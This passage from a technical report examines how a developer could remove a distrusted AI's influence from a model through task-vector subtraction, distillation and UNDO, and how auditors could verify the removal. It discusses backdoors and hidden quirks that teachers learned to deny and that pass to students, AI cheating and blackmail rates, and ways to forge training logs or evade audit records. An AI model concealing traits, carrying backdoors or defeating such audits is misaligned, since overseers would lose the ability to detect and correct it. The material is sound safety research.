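Rezaei and colleagues tested this on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The most informative of these is OLMo 2 7B, because its developer published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining on roughly 4 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned the model on the TOFU authors and then tried to remove a tenth of them. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was closest to the true answer, a retrained model's answer or one of several wrong answers. In another test, RESTOR, they trained the model on documents containing false claims about well-known subjects, which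 made it lose correct facts, and then checked whether unlearning restored them.

| Model or method | Deleted authors: true answer gone | Deleted authors: same answer as retrained model | Other authors: knowledge kept | RESTOR: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% | 37.6% |
| Trained without the data | 99% | 99% | 100% | 49.8% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the data | 84% | 42% | 82% | 47.8% |
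| MSA, checkpoint at 3,859 billion tokens | 82% | 45% | 83% | 47.6% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 2,207 billion | 76% | 40% | 85% | 46.2% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 500 billion | 78% | 31% | 64% | 45.7% |
| Ordinary task vector | 53% | 26% | 82% | 38.5% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% | 34.7% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% | 36.0% |

MSA clearly improved on the ordinary task vector. RMU removed more of the true answers and kept more of the rest, but its answers rarely resembled the retrained model's. Even MSA matched those answers less than half the time. Matching one retrained model may be too harsh a test, because a model that has never read about an invented author can only guess, and a second retrained model would probably guess differently.

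A checkpoint about 100 billion tokens old worked as well as the most recent one. A checkpoint from 3.5 trillion tokens earlier damaged knowledge of the other TOFU authors much more, but was nearly as good at restoring facts in RESTOR. The paper suggests that misinformation produces an unusually distinctive vector that stays useful even when computed from an old checkpoint. A distrusted AI's ordinary prose would presumably produce a less distinctive one.

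MSA's results depended more on whether the checkpoint had already been trained on the data than on a modest gap in time. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on TOFU again. On TOFU's forget quality metric, where a score above 0.05 passes, MSA scored 0.37 and 0.64 with two checkpoints from before the first round of TOFU training, and at most 0.00002 with checkpoints from after it.

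### A checkpoint that makes subtraction unnecessary

In Case A, the developer has the ideal checkpoint for MSA, the model at the end of pretraining. But as with merged models, calculating the vector would take more compute than repeating fine-tuning from that checkpoint without the AI's data. Here, the result would also be less reliable.

Rezaei and colleagues point out that an old checkpoint lacks everything the model learned afterwards. This matters when a small amount of unwanted data entered early and much more training followed. Suppose the distrusted AI had written only 2 billion tokens, all of which entered halfway through the invented model's pretraining. Restarting from the checkpoint before them would cost about $30 million, while one pass to compute the forget vector would cost about $6,000. MSA would be worth trying in that case, although the experiments had only 20 million tokens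 of other text after the forget set, whereas the invented model would have 10 trillion.

### No clean checkpoint, and one scaling factor

In Case B, the only weights from before the distrusted AI's data are the random initial ones. Training those on two trillion tokens would cost about $6 million and produce a full language model. The vector would contain grammar, arithmetic, tax law and everything else a model can learn from the AI's text, along with the habits the developer wants to remove. The new model and the frontier model would also have diverged from the first update. Ilharco's group worked only with models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and they cite earlier findings that averaging two networks' weights preserves accuracy if the networks share part of their training.

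Recording every weight update during the original training run wouldn't help. Rezaei and colleagues discuss amnesiac unlearning, an older method that stores these updates so the developer can later subtract the ones that used unwanted data. For the invented model's 800,000 updates, at two bytes per weight, the log would be about 320 petabytes. Since every batch contained some of the AI's text, subtracting all the affected updates would return the model to its random starting weights.

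Even if weight changes did add up, a single scaling factor couldn't separate the AI's habits from its grammar. Write the vector as $\tau = s + p$, where $s$ is what the retain set also teaches and $p$ is peculiar to the distrusted AI, and suppose the two are at right angles. The developer wants to remove $p$ and keep $s$, so the ideal result is roughly $\theta - p$. Subtracting $\lambda\tau$ misses it by a squared distance of

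$$\lambda^2 \lVert s \rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)^2 \lVert p \rVert^2$$

which is smallest at

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert p \rVert^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert p \rVert^2}$$

If $s$ is ten times as long as $p$, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.01, which leaves 99% of the AI's peculiarities in place. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would remove all of them, along with all the shared knowledge.

MSA's retain vector offers a better chance. As with gradient difference, the developer could match the AI's documents with other people's on the same subjects, so that most of what the two vectors share cancels. Ilharco's group found that the difference between two vectors can carry useful information. They took a vector for judging whether Amazon reviews are positive, added the difference between vectors trained on unlabeled Yelp and Amazon text, and raised a small model's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 88.6% to 89.9%.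 In image models, they also found that a vector's direction settles early and a few hundred steps are enough. For the invented model, 300 updates would cost about $23,000 per vector.

The cancellation would have to be very precise, though. If $s$ is ten times as long as $p$ and each training run reproduces it with an independent error of 10%, the remaining error would be about 1.4 times as long as $p$. Real runs can vary much more than that. In the *Unmerge* experiments, the weight changes of two networks retrained on the same data differed by about 72% of their length, while the original network differed from a retrained one by 75%. Fine-tuning two copies of one checkpoint should be more consistent than training from scratch, but none of these studies measured that consistency for one author's prose against another's.

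A planted backdoor might be easier to separate, because it should have little in common with ordinary text. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) removed backdoor triggers from image models by subtracting a vector learned from a proxy task. Further training on clean data moved the weights almost at right angles to that vector and didn't reliably remove the triggers. Subtraction may therefore remove backdoors that further clean training can't, but the developer would first need examples of the corruption to build the proxy task.

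The developer also has to choose the scaling factors. Rezaei and colleagues tried 15 to 25 combinations for TOFU and picked the best partly by how closely the answers matched a retrained model's. A developer in Case B has no retrained model to compare with. The forget sets were also small, with 400 questions and answers in TOFU and four books in MUSE. *Unmerge* reports a preliminary TOFU test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its method reached a forget quality of 0.13 and kept most of the model's utility, but the fictional authors to be forgotten were again a separate subject that the model had only just learned.

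## Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Gradient ascent, RMU and task vectors all edit the contaminated weights, so traces of the old training may survive in them. After unlearning, a developer could train a new model to imitate the edited model's behaviour, then discard the old weights.

Training a student model to imitate a teacher is known as distillation. Instead of learning only from the token that really came next, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If $p_T(a)$ and $p_S(a)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $a$, the loss at each position is

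$$-\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student therefore learns to copy whatever shows in the teacher's predictions on that text. If the teacher's weights still hold something that never affects those predictions, the student has no reason to acquire it.

### Suppressing a skill before distilling

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two made nearly the same predictions in both languages. In a relearning test, the bilingual model still recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned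 it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

In practice a developer has no retrained model to imitate, so the method uses a suppressed one:

1. Suppress the unwanted skill in the original model with an approximate method.
2. Create a student of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the student on the suppressed model's probabilities over the original training text.

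For the first step, Lee and colleagues tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what uniform guessing would give, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Suppression used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the text for the third step needed no labels. In a second set of experiments, they removed multiplication and division from a model with 300 million parameters while keeping addition and subtraction.

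The relearning tests were severe, running for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic, with the best result taken from ten learning rates. The suppressed models relearned quickly, while the distilled students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model trained on filtered data. Even the filtered arithmetic model reached about 50% under this test, according to the authors' replies to critics in *distillation robustifies unlearning*, an online discussion of the work.

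Distillation worked less well when the teacher had unlearned poorly. After RMU, the arithmetic model correctly answered 62% of addition and subtraction problems and still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems. After MaxEnt, it answered 80% and 1.3% correctly, and the student distilled from it resisted relearning better than the RMU model's student. *DUET* (2026) also reports poor results from distilling a teacher that had forgotten the Harry Potter books through gradient ascent.

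### Starting from damaged weights

Training a student from random weights takes about as long as retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version, UNDO, in which the student is a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is a set of random weights like those at the start of an ordinary training run. When $\alpha$ is 0, the student starts as the suppressed model, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, it starts entirely random. Most of the experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so at $\alpha = 0.6$ the student kept 40% of each weight's value and a little noise was added. Distillation stopped when the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep, or after one pass through the training set.

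More damage made the skill harder to relearn but took longer to repair. On a scale where the suppressed model scores 0% and the filtered model 100%, UNDO reached about 50% with roughly 30% of the training steps of a full run. At its strongest setting, it matched the filtered model with 60–80% of the steps. One critic in the online discussion found these results underwhelming because they had hoped for nearly complete removal with 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

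The largest published test of UNDO appears to be Lee and colleagues' attempt to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the model resisted relearning better than after suppression alone, but its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 55% to 49%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the score fell to 25%, the level expected from random guessing. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, whereas the original model trained on 2 trillion. That is plausible, since their small models needed 20–35% of their training data to recover from the same damage.

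Larger models would gain more from a method like this, because suppression seems to weaken with size. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, RMU lost its resistance to fine-tuning faster than data filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, an RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model trained with the medical tokens hidden.

### More expensive than retraining

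The published 60–80% counts only the student's training steps, but the teacher also has to read all the text. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives the total for a teacher with $N_T$ parameters, a student with $N_S$ and $D$ tokens:

$$C \approx 2N_T D + 6N_S D$$

When the two models are the same size, distillation therefore takes a third more computation per token than ordinary training. The table applies this to the invented model, using the same prices as before and counting 18 trillion tokens as a full run. It assumes that percentages from models with 100 to 300 million parameters also hold at 200 billion, which nobody has checked.

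| Method | Student's training steps | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the retain set | 100% | 2.16 × 10²⁵ | $55 million |
| Distilling into a random student | 100% | 2.88 × 10²⁵ | $73 million |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60–80% | 1.7–2.3 × 10²⁵ | $44–58 million |
| UNDO, half the robustness | 30% | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | $22 million |

At its strongest setting, UNDO would cost between 80% and 107% as much as retraining, and the result would be less clean.

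Better distillation might reduce the compute required. A critic in the online discussion had expected distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as pretraining. The authors were also surprised by how much it took, and suggested that they had chosen poor distillation settings or had trained their original models too briefly. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, judges that imitating a pretrained model probably takes less compute than training it did, but is unsure whether anyone could reproduce GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student and teacher models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. With enough data or compute, it could not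 reach a lower loss than ordinary training.

Two kinds of developer might still want the method. The first already plans to distil its model into a smaller one. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens would cost about $24 million, mostly for running the teacher on those tokens, and suppressing a trait in the teacher beforehand would add almost nothing. The second has no provenance records, so it can't exclude the distrusted AI's documents and retrain, but it has identified a trait and can collect examples of it.

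Redwood Research expects that a developer can copy what a model learned in reinforcement learning back into its base model for a tiny fraction of the original cost. In Case A, if 100 billion tokens of the contaminated model's answers were enough, generating them and training the clean checkpoint on them would cost about $0.6 million, while repeating post-training would cost about $16 million.

### A teacher with the same ancestry

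The saving in Case A comes from training the clean checkpoint on the output of a model that learned from the distrusted AI. That output is new AI-generated data that derives from the same AI as the data the developer wants to remove. Case B has the same problem, because every probability the student learns from depends on weights that the forget set helped shape. Distillation therefore can't be exact unlearning, and no one has proved the guarantee that certified unlearning requires.

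The experiments on Korean and multiplication mostly avoided this difficulty. A suppressed model's predictions about English text contain little Korean, whereas a distrusted AI's habits could affect predictions on any subject. Lee's group saw a milder form of the problem in a preliminary test on children's stories. They removed the forget set from the distillation text without suppressing anything in the teacher, and the student still learned the unwanted material. One of them gave the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. Given a harmless sentence about the known location, the teacher also assigns a high probability to the secret one.

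Leaving the distrusted AI's documents out of the distillation text would therefore not remove their influence. The developer should still leave them out if it can, because the student can learn from the text independently of the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in teachers from three model families and distilled them on prompts of which 5% contained the trigger. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in an instruction, but their students responded only when it came at the end. Students trained on the same data without a teacher did the same, which suggests that the distilled students had learned the backdoor from the data.

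#### Students related to the teacher

Subliminal learning is generally easiest when teacher and student share a base model, as they would in Case A. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested it in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* with 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Each of 14 teachers had a hidden quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had learned to deny it. The students trained on the teachers' probabilities for answers to ordinary chat questions.

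When asked directly, students built on the teacher's own base admitted to the quirk in 65% of answers at the most revealing point in training, compared with 22% for the teachers themselves. A student that shared only the teacher's pretraining admitted to it in 63% of answers, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which differed in size as well as base, did so in only 18%. Removing every answer that displayed the quirk made no significant difference in a version trained on text alone. These figures measure whether students knew about their quirk, not whether they acted on it.

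Two other studies measured behaviour. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, then distilled them on data without examples of the backdoor. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used teachers that took unsafe actions when operating software.

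| Study | Teacher and student | Student learned from | Unwanted behaviour before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Gemma 4B, same model | Teacher's text | 1.5% → 1.5% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Gemma 4B, same model | Teacher's probabilities | 1.5% → 85.5% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Gemma 4B to Gemma 2B | Teacher's probabilities | 1.5% → 56.5% |
| *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors* | Llama 8B, same model | Records of actions | 1.2% → 35.5% |
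| *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors* | Llama 8B to Llama 3B | Records of actions | 3.6% → 16.6% |

The backdoor results are for the most effective of four triggers, which consisted of common words. The Llama results are averages of three runs that varied widely, from 0% to 28% for the smaller student. In both studies, a smaller student from the same family also acquired some of the behaviour, but less of it.

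Training on text blocked the backdoor almost completely but did not block all transfer. In the same study, knowledge of a science test passed to student models even through lists of numbers. Text is also expensive in Case B. If the teacher had to write all 18 trillion tokens at 10% utilisation, generating them would cost about $46 million and training on them another $55 million.

#### Students that start afresh

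In Case B the student could start from new random weights or have a different architecture. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that hidden transfer requires a shared initialisation, because only similar networks would connect the same trait to the same small shifts in output. If so, such a student would be safe, but Tang and colleagues found that simple preferences can pass between unrelated models. When students learned from probabilities, a shared origin didn't consistently increase transfer. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed on more of its preference than a teacher built on the student's own base.

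Part of the reason may be that some hidden signals are quite simple. Tang's group replaced a teacher's number sequences with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, training a copy of the teacher on these random sequences still produced 40–92% of the original effect. A student can learn these frequencies without sharing its teacher's internal structure.

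Preferences can pass between unrelated larger models too. Prasanna and colleagues gave a Qwen model a favourite animal, removed every answer that hinted at it, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the remaining text. The Llama model named the animal 34% of the time. Training on 1,000 examples sixteen times each, instead of 16,000 examples once, reduced this to 2% with no loss of mathematical skill. That might help in Case A, but a model that has to learn facts about the world from scratch needs most of its text.

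Giving the student a new initialisation or architecture probably weakens complex hidden traits but may do little against simple ones. It does not remove habits that are visible in the teacher's ordinary predictions, because the student is trained to copy those predictions. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that a teacher's exact pattern of outputs contains enough information for training to rebuild a similar internal structure, even if no single output is bad. Nobody has tested this for something as complex as a concealed goal.

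Combining several teachers might interfere with hidden signals. In a small digit-recognition experiment, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) found that averaging the outputs of two teachers with different initial weights cut the student's covertly learned accuracy from 64.3% to 34.8%, and using five teachers cut it to 19.8%. But if all the teachers had trained on the distrusted AI's text, averaging would preserve any visible habit they shared.

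UNDO saves compute by keeping part of the suppressed model's weights, so the student starts out similar to its teacher and may also keep some of the distrusted AI's influence directly. Settings that use less compute make the two models more similar at the start. Lee and colleagues measured how this affects relearning, but not whether it makes hidden traits pass more easily to the student.

If the developer has a trusted model, it would be a better teacher than a suppressed one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a well-behaved teacher could correct a misaligned student even on the kind of data that had misaligned it, and that misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. The teacher's behaviour mattered more than the subject of the text. This is encouraging if suppression really corrects the teacher, but worrying if it only hides the trait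 on the developer's test questions.

In these transfer experiments, researchers planted the trait in the teacher by fine-tuning or with an instruction, and didn't try to suppress it before distilling. No published experiment seems to have pretrained a model on a distrusted AI's text, suppressed the resulting trait, and then distilled that model into a new student. In a small version, with models of a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, training the contaminated model, a student and a retrained model for comparison would cost only about $5,000, excluding the cost of producing the AI's text.

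## Checking whether the data's influence is gone

After a developer retrains or edits its model, an outside auditor, such as a regulator or a large customer, may have to decide whether to accept the developer's claim that the distrusted AI's influence is gone. The auditor can't determine this from the new weights.

### Why weights alone prove nothing

Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that training can reach the same weights with or without a given document. In the simplest case, the document has an exact duplicate, and if the developer deletes one copy and trains on the other in its place, the resulting model is the same.

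Near-duplicate batches have almost the same effect, because an update depends only on the average gradient of its batch:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

Here $b$ is the number of examples and $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$. Suppose the gradients of single examples vary around their mean with total variance $\sigma^2$. The average over a random batch then has variance $\sigma^2/b$, so it lies within a distance $r$ of the mean with probability at least

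$$1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,r^2}$$

Two batches that both meet this condition are at most $2r$ apart. For any $r$, large enough batches almost certainly meet it, so a batch that contains the unwanted document is close to many batches that don't.

A developer could use this to fake a retraining run. It keeps its old weights and training log, but replaces every logged batch that contained the document with one that doesn't and that produces almost the same update. The log then describes a plausible run without the document. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images. The best of many random batches reproduced the original update to within about $10^{-6}$.

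"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed. This fits the formal definitions of exact and certified unlearning, which compare the distribution of models produced by unlearning with the distribution produced by retraining without the data. An auditor who receives one set of weights has a single sample from one of those distributions and can't tell which one it came from.

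### What training records can show

The useful evidence is therefore a record of the run. Most records rely on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing any part of a file changes its hash unpredictably, so a developer can publish the hash to commit to the file without revealing it.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | How a dishonest developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
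| List of documents, with a hash for each | Whether a particular text is on the list | Reword the text, so that its hash changes |
| Provenance labels | Who supposedly wrote each document | Put the AI's text under another name |
| Batch order, random seeds and learning rates | How to repeat the run | Write a forged log afterwards |
| Hashes of checkpoints, published during training | That nobody has altered the checkpoints since | Add undeclared text between checkpoints |
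| Starting weights | Where the run supposedly began | Start from a contaminated model |

The log in Abdullah X's bit-exact replay system contains error-detecting codes that guard against accidental damage, but someone who deliberately edited the log could recompute them. The system also computes a stronger hash of the whole log, which helps only if the developer published it before having a reason to lie.

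Forging is harder than the first experiments suggested. Even honest reruns differ slightly because of rounding, so an auditor must tolerate some error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this rounding error on four models with up to 5.7 million parameters. When a forger replaced every example in a batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times as large as the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic and about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a less precise format. When the forger replaced only one example out of 100 in bfloat16, the mismatch was much smaller and sometimes matched the rounding error.

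Hiding a tenth of the data would require far more forgery than hiding one example. In Case B, with documents of 1,000 tokens, the developer would have to replace about 2,500 of the 25,000 documents in each of 800,000 batches. Random differences grow with the square root of the number of documents replaced, so the mismatch in the batch's gradient would be about 50 times as large as for one document. If the AI's documents also have a different average gradient from other people's, random replacements leave an error of a tenth of that difference, however large the batch. A distinctive influence is therefore harder to hide this way. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that datasets that allow forgery are rare, though a forger can search for one.

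The auditor still has to choose a sensible tolerance for error. Suliman and colleagues found no error when they repeated a run on the same type of GPU with deterministic settings. Between two types of GPU, an honest run could be off by $10^{-6}$, 100 times the error they usually saw on one type. An auditor should therefore test on the developer's kind of hardware, or first measure how much an honest run differs between that hardware and their own.

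Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, block forging by taking the order of the data out of the developer's hands. The developer hashes every document $d_i$, joins the hashes to a random number $r$, and hashes the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ r\big)$$

The seed $s$ then determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If someone later changes one character of one document, the seed and the entire order change, and the new order does not match the saved checkpoints.

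To check that fit, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts text better for a short time after training on it. The auditor tests each checkpoint on a sample of the text that the log places immediately before it. Testing on 1% of the text costs about 1.3% as much as training, or $0.7 million for a retrained version of the invented model. In runs of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the method detected a log assembled from two different runs, checkpoints made by interpolation instead of training, and claims to have trained on text that the model had skipped.

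This check can't reveal undeclared text, because the auditor doesn't know what to test. A developer could train on the declared 18 trillion tokens and add the distrusted AI's text back in. To catch this, the auditor has to repeat parts of the training run. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, the 720,000 updates would divide into 720 stretches. If it added the text throughout, repeating any one stretch would probably show a mismatch, at a cost of about $76,000. If it added text to only eight stretches, the auditor would have to repeat about 225 at random, for $17 million, to have a 95% chance of including one of the eight. Choi and colleagues warn that their method misses small additions and so can't rule out a planted backdoor. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the run is under way.

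*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training update as it happens. It adds fingerprints of the weights, optimizer state and batch to a signed chain, and occasionally repeats a randomly chosen update. A verifier can then check whether a particular text was in the run. The software slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%, a slowdown that would add about $10 million to the cost of retraining the invented model. The fast version depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own machines, and the guarantee fails if the developer can forge that program's behaviour. To confirm that a text was absent, the verifier also needs access to the training data.

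Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust, because they let a developer prove mathematically that it did a computation without revealing the inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning, with defences against two known forging attacks. The proofs are still slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving 720,000 updates of the invented model would take up to 450 years on the same equipment.

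Even with a perfect record of one run, an auditor can't rule out a second, secret run. At a minimum, the auditor should check that the hash of the weights in use matches the last hash in the record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the training chips log hashes of the weights, which the developer must later match to its declared runs.

A false claim about who wrote a text is the hardest fraud to detect, because a hash identifies the text but not its writer. An auditor could compare samples of the training data with the distrusted AI's output logs, if anyone kept them. A search for exact matches would miss reworded text, which could still carry the AI's habits.

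### Comparing answers and capabilities

Behavioural tests can refute a claim of removal but can't prove one. The developer should commit to a hash of the final weights before it learns the auditor's questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a way to prove claims about a model without revealing its weights, warns that a developer who knows the test data in advance can fit the model to it.

Since TOFU's forget quality is a p-value, a high score means only that the test found no difference between the unlearned and retrained models. When 5% of the authors in the dataset are removed, the test covers only 200 questions, so it usually detects a difference only when the two models' cumulative score distributions differ somewhere by at least 14 percentage points. Yoon and colleagues add that several later studies dropped the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the right answer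 as success.

In Case B, the contaminated model might pass such a test without any unlearning. Suppose, as before, that retraining would raise the loss on the distrusted AI's text by 0.01 per token, and that losses vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3. The same statistical test would need more than 20,000 documents to detect the difference. With 200 documents, it would not distinguish the contaminated model from the retrained one.

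Questions about derived knowledge test whether the model still has abilities it gained from the deleted data. If the distrusted AI had written NVIDIA's legal datasets, for example, an unlearned model that kept the whole ten-point gain from them would be suspect, even if it could no longer recite a single document. The same test should include rewording and translation, since Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which these often recovered supposedly forgotten content. It is hard to decide how much ability should remain, because a model retrained without the deleted data might have learned the same law from other sources.

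### Looking for traces of particular documents

Membership inference is a method for guessing from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used it to calculate a minimum value for the $\varepsilon$ in certified unlearning. In each trial, they trained on a random half of some candidate data (about a tenth of the training data), applied the unlearning method to that half, and used a program to guess from the finished model which half they had trained on. If the unlearning had worked, the guesses would be little better than chance.

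| Method | Minimum ε, photographs | Minimum ε, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Newton-style step with noise | 142.5 | 4.2 |
| Noisy fine-tuning, certified | about 0 | not tested |

After gradient ascent, the image model classified 59% of the deleted photographs correctly, compared with 54% of new ones. The audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 79.5, though an auditor who looked only at accuracy might have accepted the result. The proof for the Newton-style method assumes a convex loss, and this network's loss is not convex.

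A low value is weaker evidence than a high one. Noisy fine-tuning, which Koloskova helped to develop, scored about zero even when the researchers set its target $\varepsilon$ to 100,000, a level at which the certificate guarantees nothing. Either the method removes far more than has been proved or the audit missed what was left. The audit also needs many models. The tests of uncertified methods used 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and 10 to evaluate them. That many runs would cost about $3.5 billion for the invented model.

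A cheaper test on a single model would compare how well it predicts the AI's deleted documents with how well it predicts new ones that the same AI writes for the test. This is likely to be weak for pretraining data, because a typical document appears once among 20 trillion tokens, and Choi and colleagues found that a model's advantage in predicting a text it has trained on fades as training continues. A contaminated model could therefore pass the test because of ordinary forgetting. The test also can't detect habits the model picked up from the AI, because the AI's new documents have the same habits as its old ones and the model would predict both equally well.

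Unusually bad predictions can also reveal the deleted data. If a model gives the deleted documents a lower probability than comparable new ones, someone has probably suppressed them. The MUSE benchmark therefore compares the unlearned model's result with a retrained model's.

### Bringing the material back

Relearning tests measure whether an unlearned model picks up the removed material faster than a clean model could learn it. In a stricter version, Deeb and Roger (2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, the information must still have been in the weights.

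A test that uses the missing material itself needs a clean model's relearning speed for comparison, as SGTM's did, but this design doesn't.

A habit is harder to test this way because it runs through all of the AI's text and can't be divided into separate facts. Fine-tuning on that text might also teach the habit again, even if the text shows no sign of it, as experiments on subliminal learning found. If the habit returns, that is evidence of remaining influence only if a clean model doesn't acquire it from the same fine-tuning. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the influence is gone either, since Rosati and colleagues found that rewriting the weights in an equivalent form can undo the slowdown.

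Compressing the model is a quicker check. Storing a weight in 4 bits allows only 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08, those values are about 0.01 apart, so an edit of 0.001 is lost to rounding about nine times out of ten. Suppression that depends on many tiny edits can therefore fail after compression, as SimNPO's did with the deleted books. The check is quick enough to run on every edited model, but passing it shows only that the edits were large enough to survive rounding.

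### Auditing for a known trait

When the auditor knows what the distrusted AI may have passed on, it can test for that directly. The number of trials limits what a clean result means. If the trait appears in none of $n$ independent trials, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The GRAFT model that never cheated on 99 tasks could therefore still cheat on 3% of similar ones. An auditor needs about 30,000 trials to show that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 attempts.

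A blackmail rate of zero may also be the wrong target, since Nemotron 3 Super's original rate was 5%. After training on rewritten answers, its rate rose to 8.7%. Reliably distinguishing these two rates takes about 700 trials per model, and the auditor must already know the original rate.

Ordinary trials won't reveal a backdoor if nobody types its trigger. An auditor could also train a student model on the suspect model's answers and question the student. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, the answers of students built on the same base model as their teachers disclosed hidden quirks more readily than the teachers' answers did. This could expose a trait that the suspect model has learned to deny, but the auditor still has to ask roughly the right question.

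### Small models as a substitute for the missing reference

Most of these tests compare results with those of a clean model, which doesn't exist at frontier scale. A developer that had paid to retrain a model without the data would use that model. Qiu and colleagues point out that outside auditors can't train their own either, because they have no access to proprietary data. Even a single retrained model would be a weak basis for comparison, since Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning in terms of distributions of models.

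The practical substitute is to train small models in pairs, one with the distrusted AI's text and one without. The table uses the same ratio of 100 tokens per active parameter as the invented model.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Cost of a run with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 200 billion | $6,000 |
| 6 billion | 600 billion | $55,000 |
| 20 billion | 2 trillion | $610,000 |

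Three pairs at each size would cost about $3.8 million, or 7% of a full retraining run. The auditor measures the gap between the contaminated and clean models on each test, works out how it changes with size, and extends the trend to 200 billion parameters. The auditor then subtracts the predicted gap from the original frontier model's score to estimate how a clean version would score. The auditor can first test this method by predicting the gap at 20 billion parameters from the two smaller sizes. The developer can also try its unlearning method on the small contaminated models and compare the results with their clean counterparts.

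This is the best reference available for an edited model, but extending the trend is risky because the last step covers a hundredfold increase in compute. GRAM kept its quality up to 5 billion parameters, but RMU's resistance to relearning fell further behind that of filtering as models grew. A method that passes on small models could fail on the large one.

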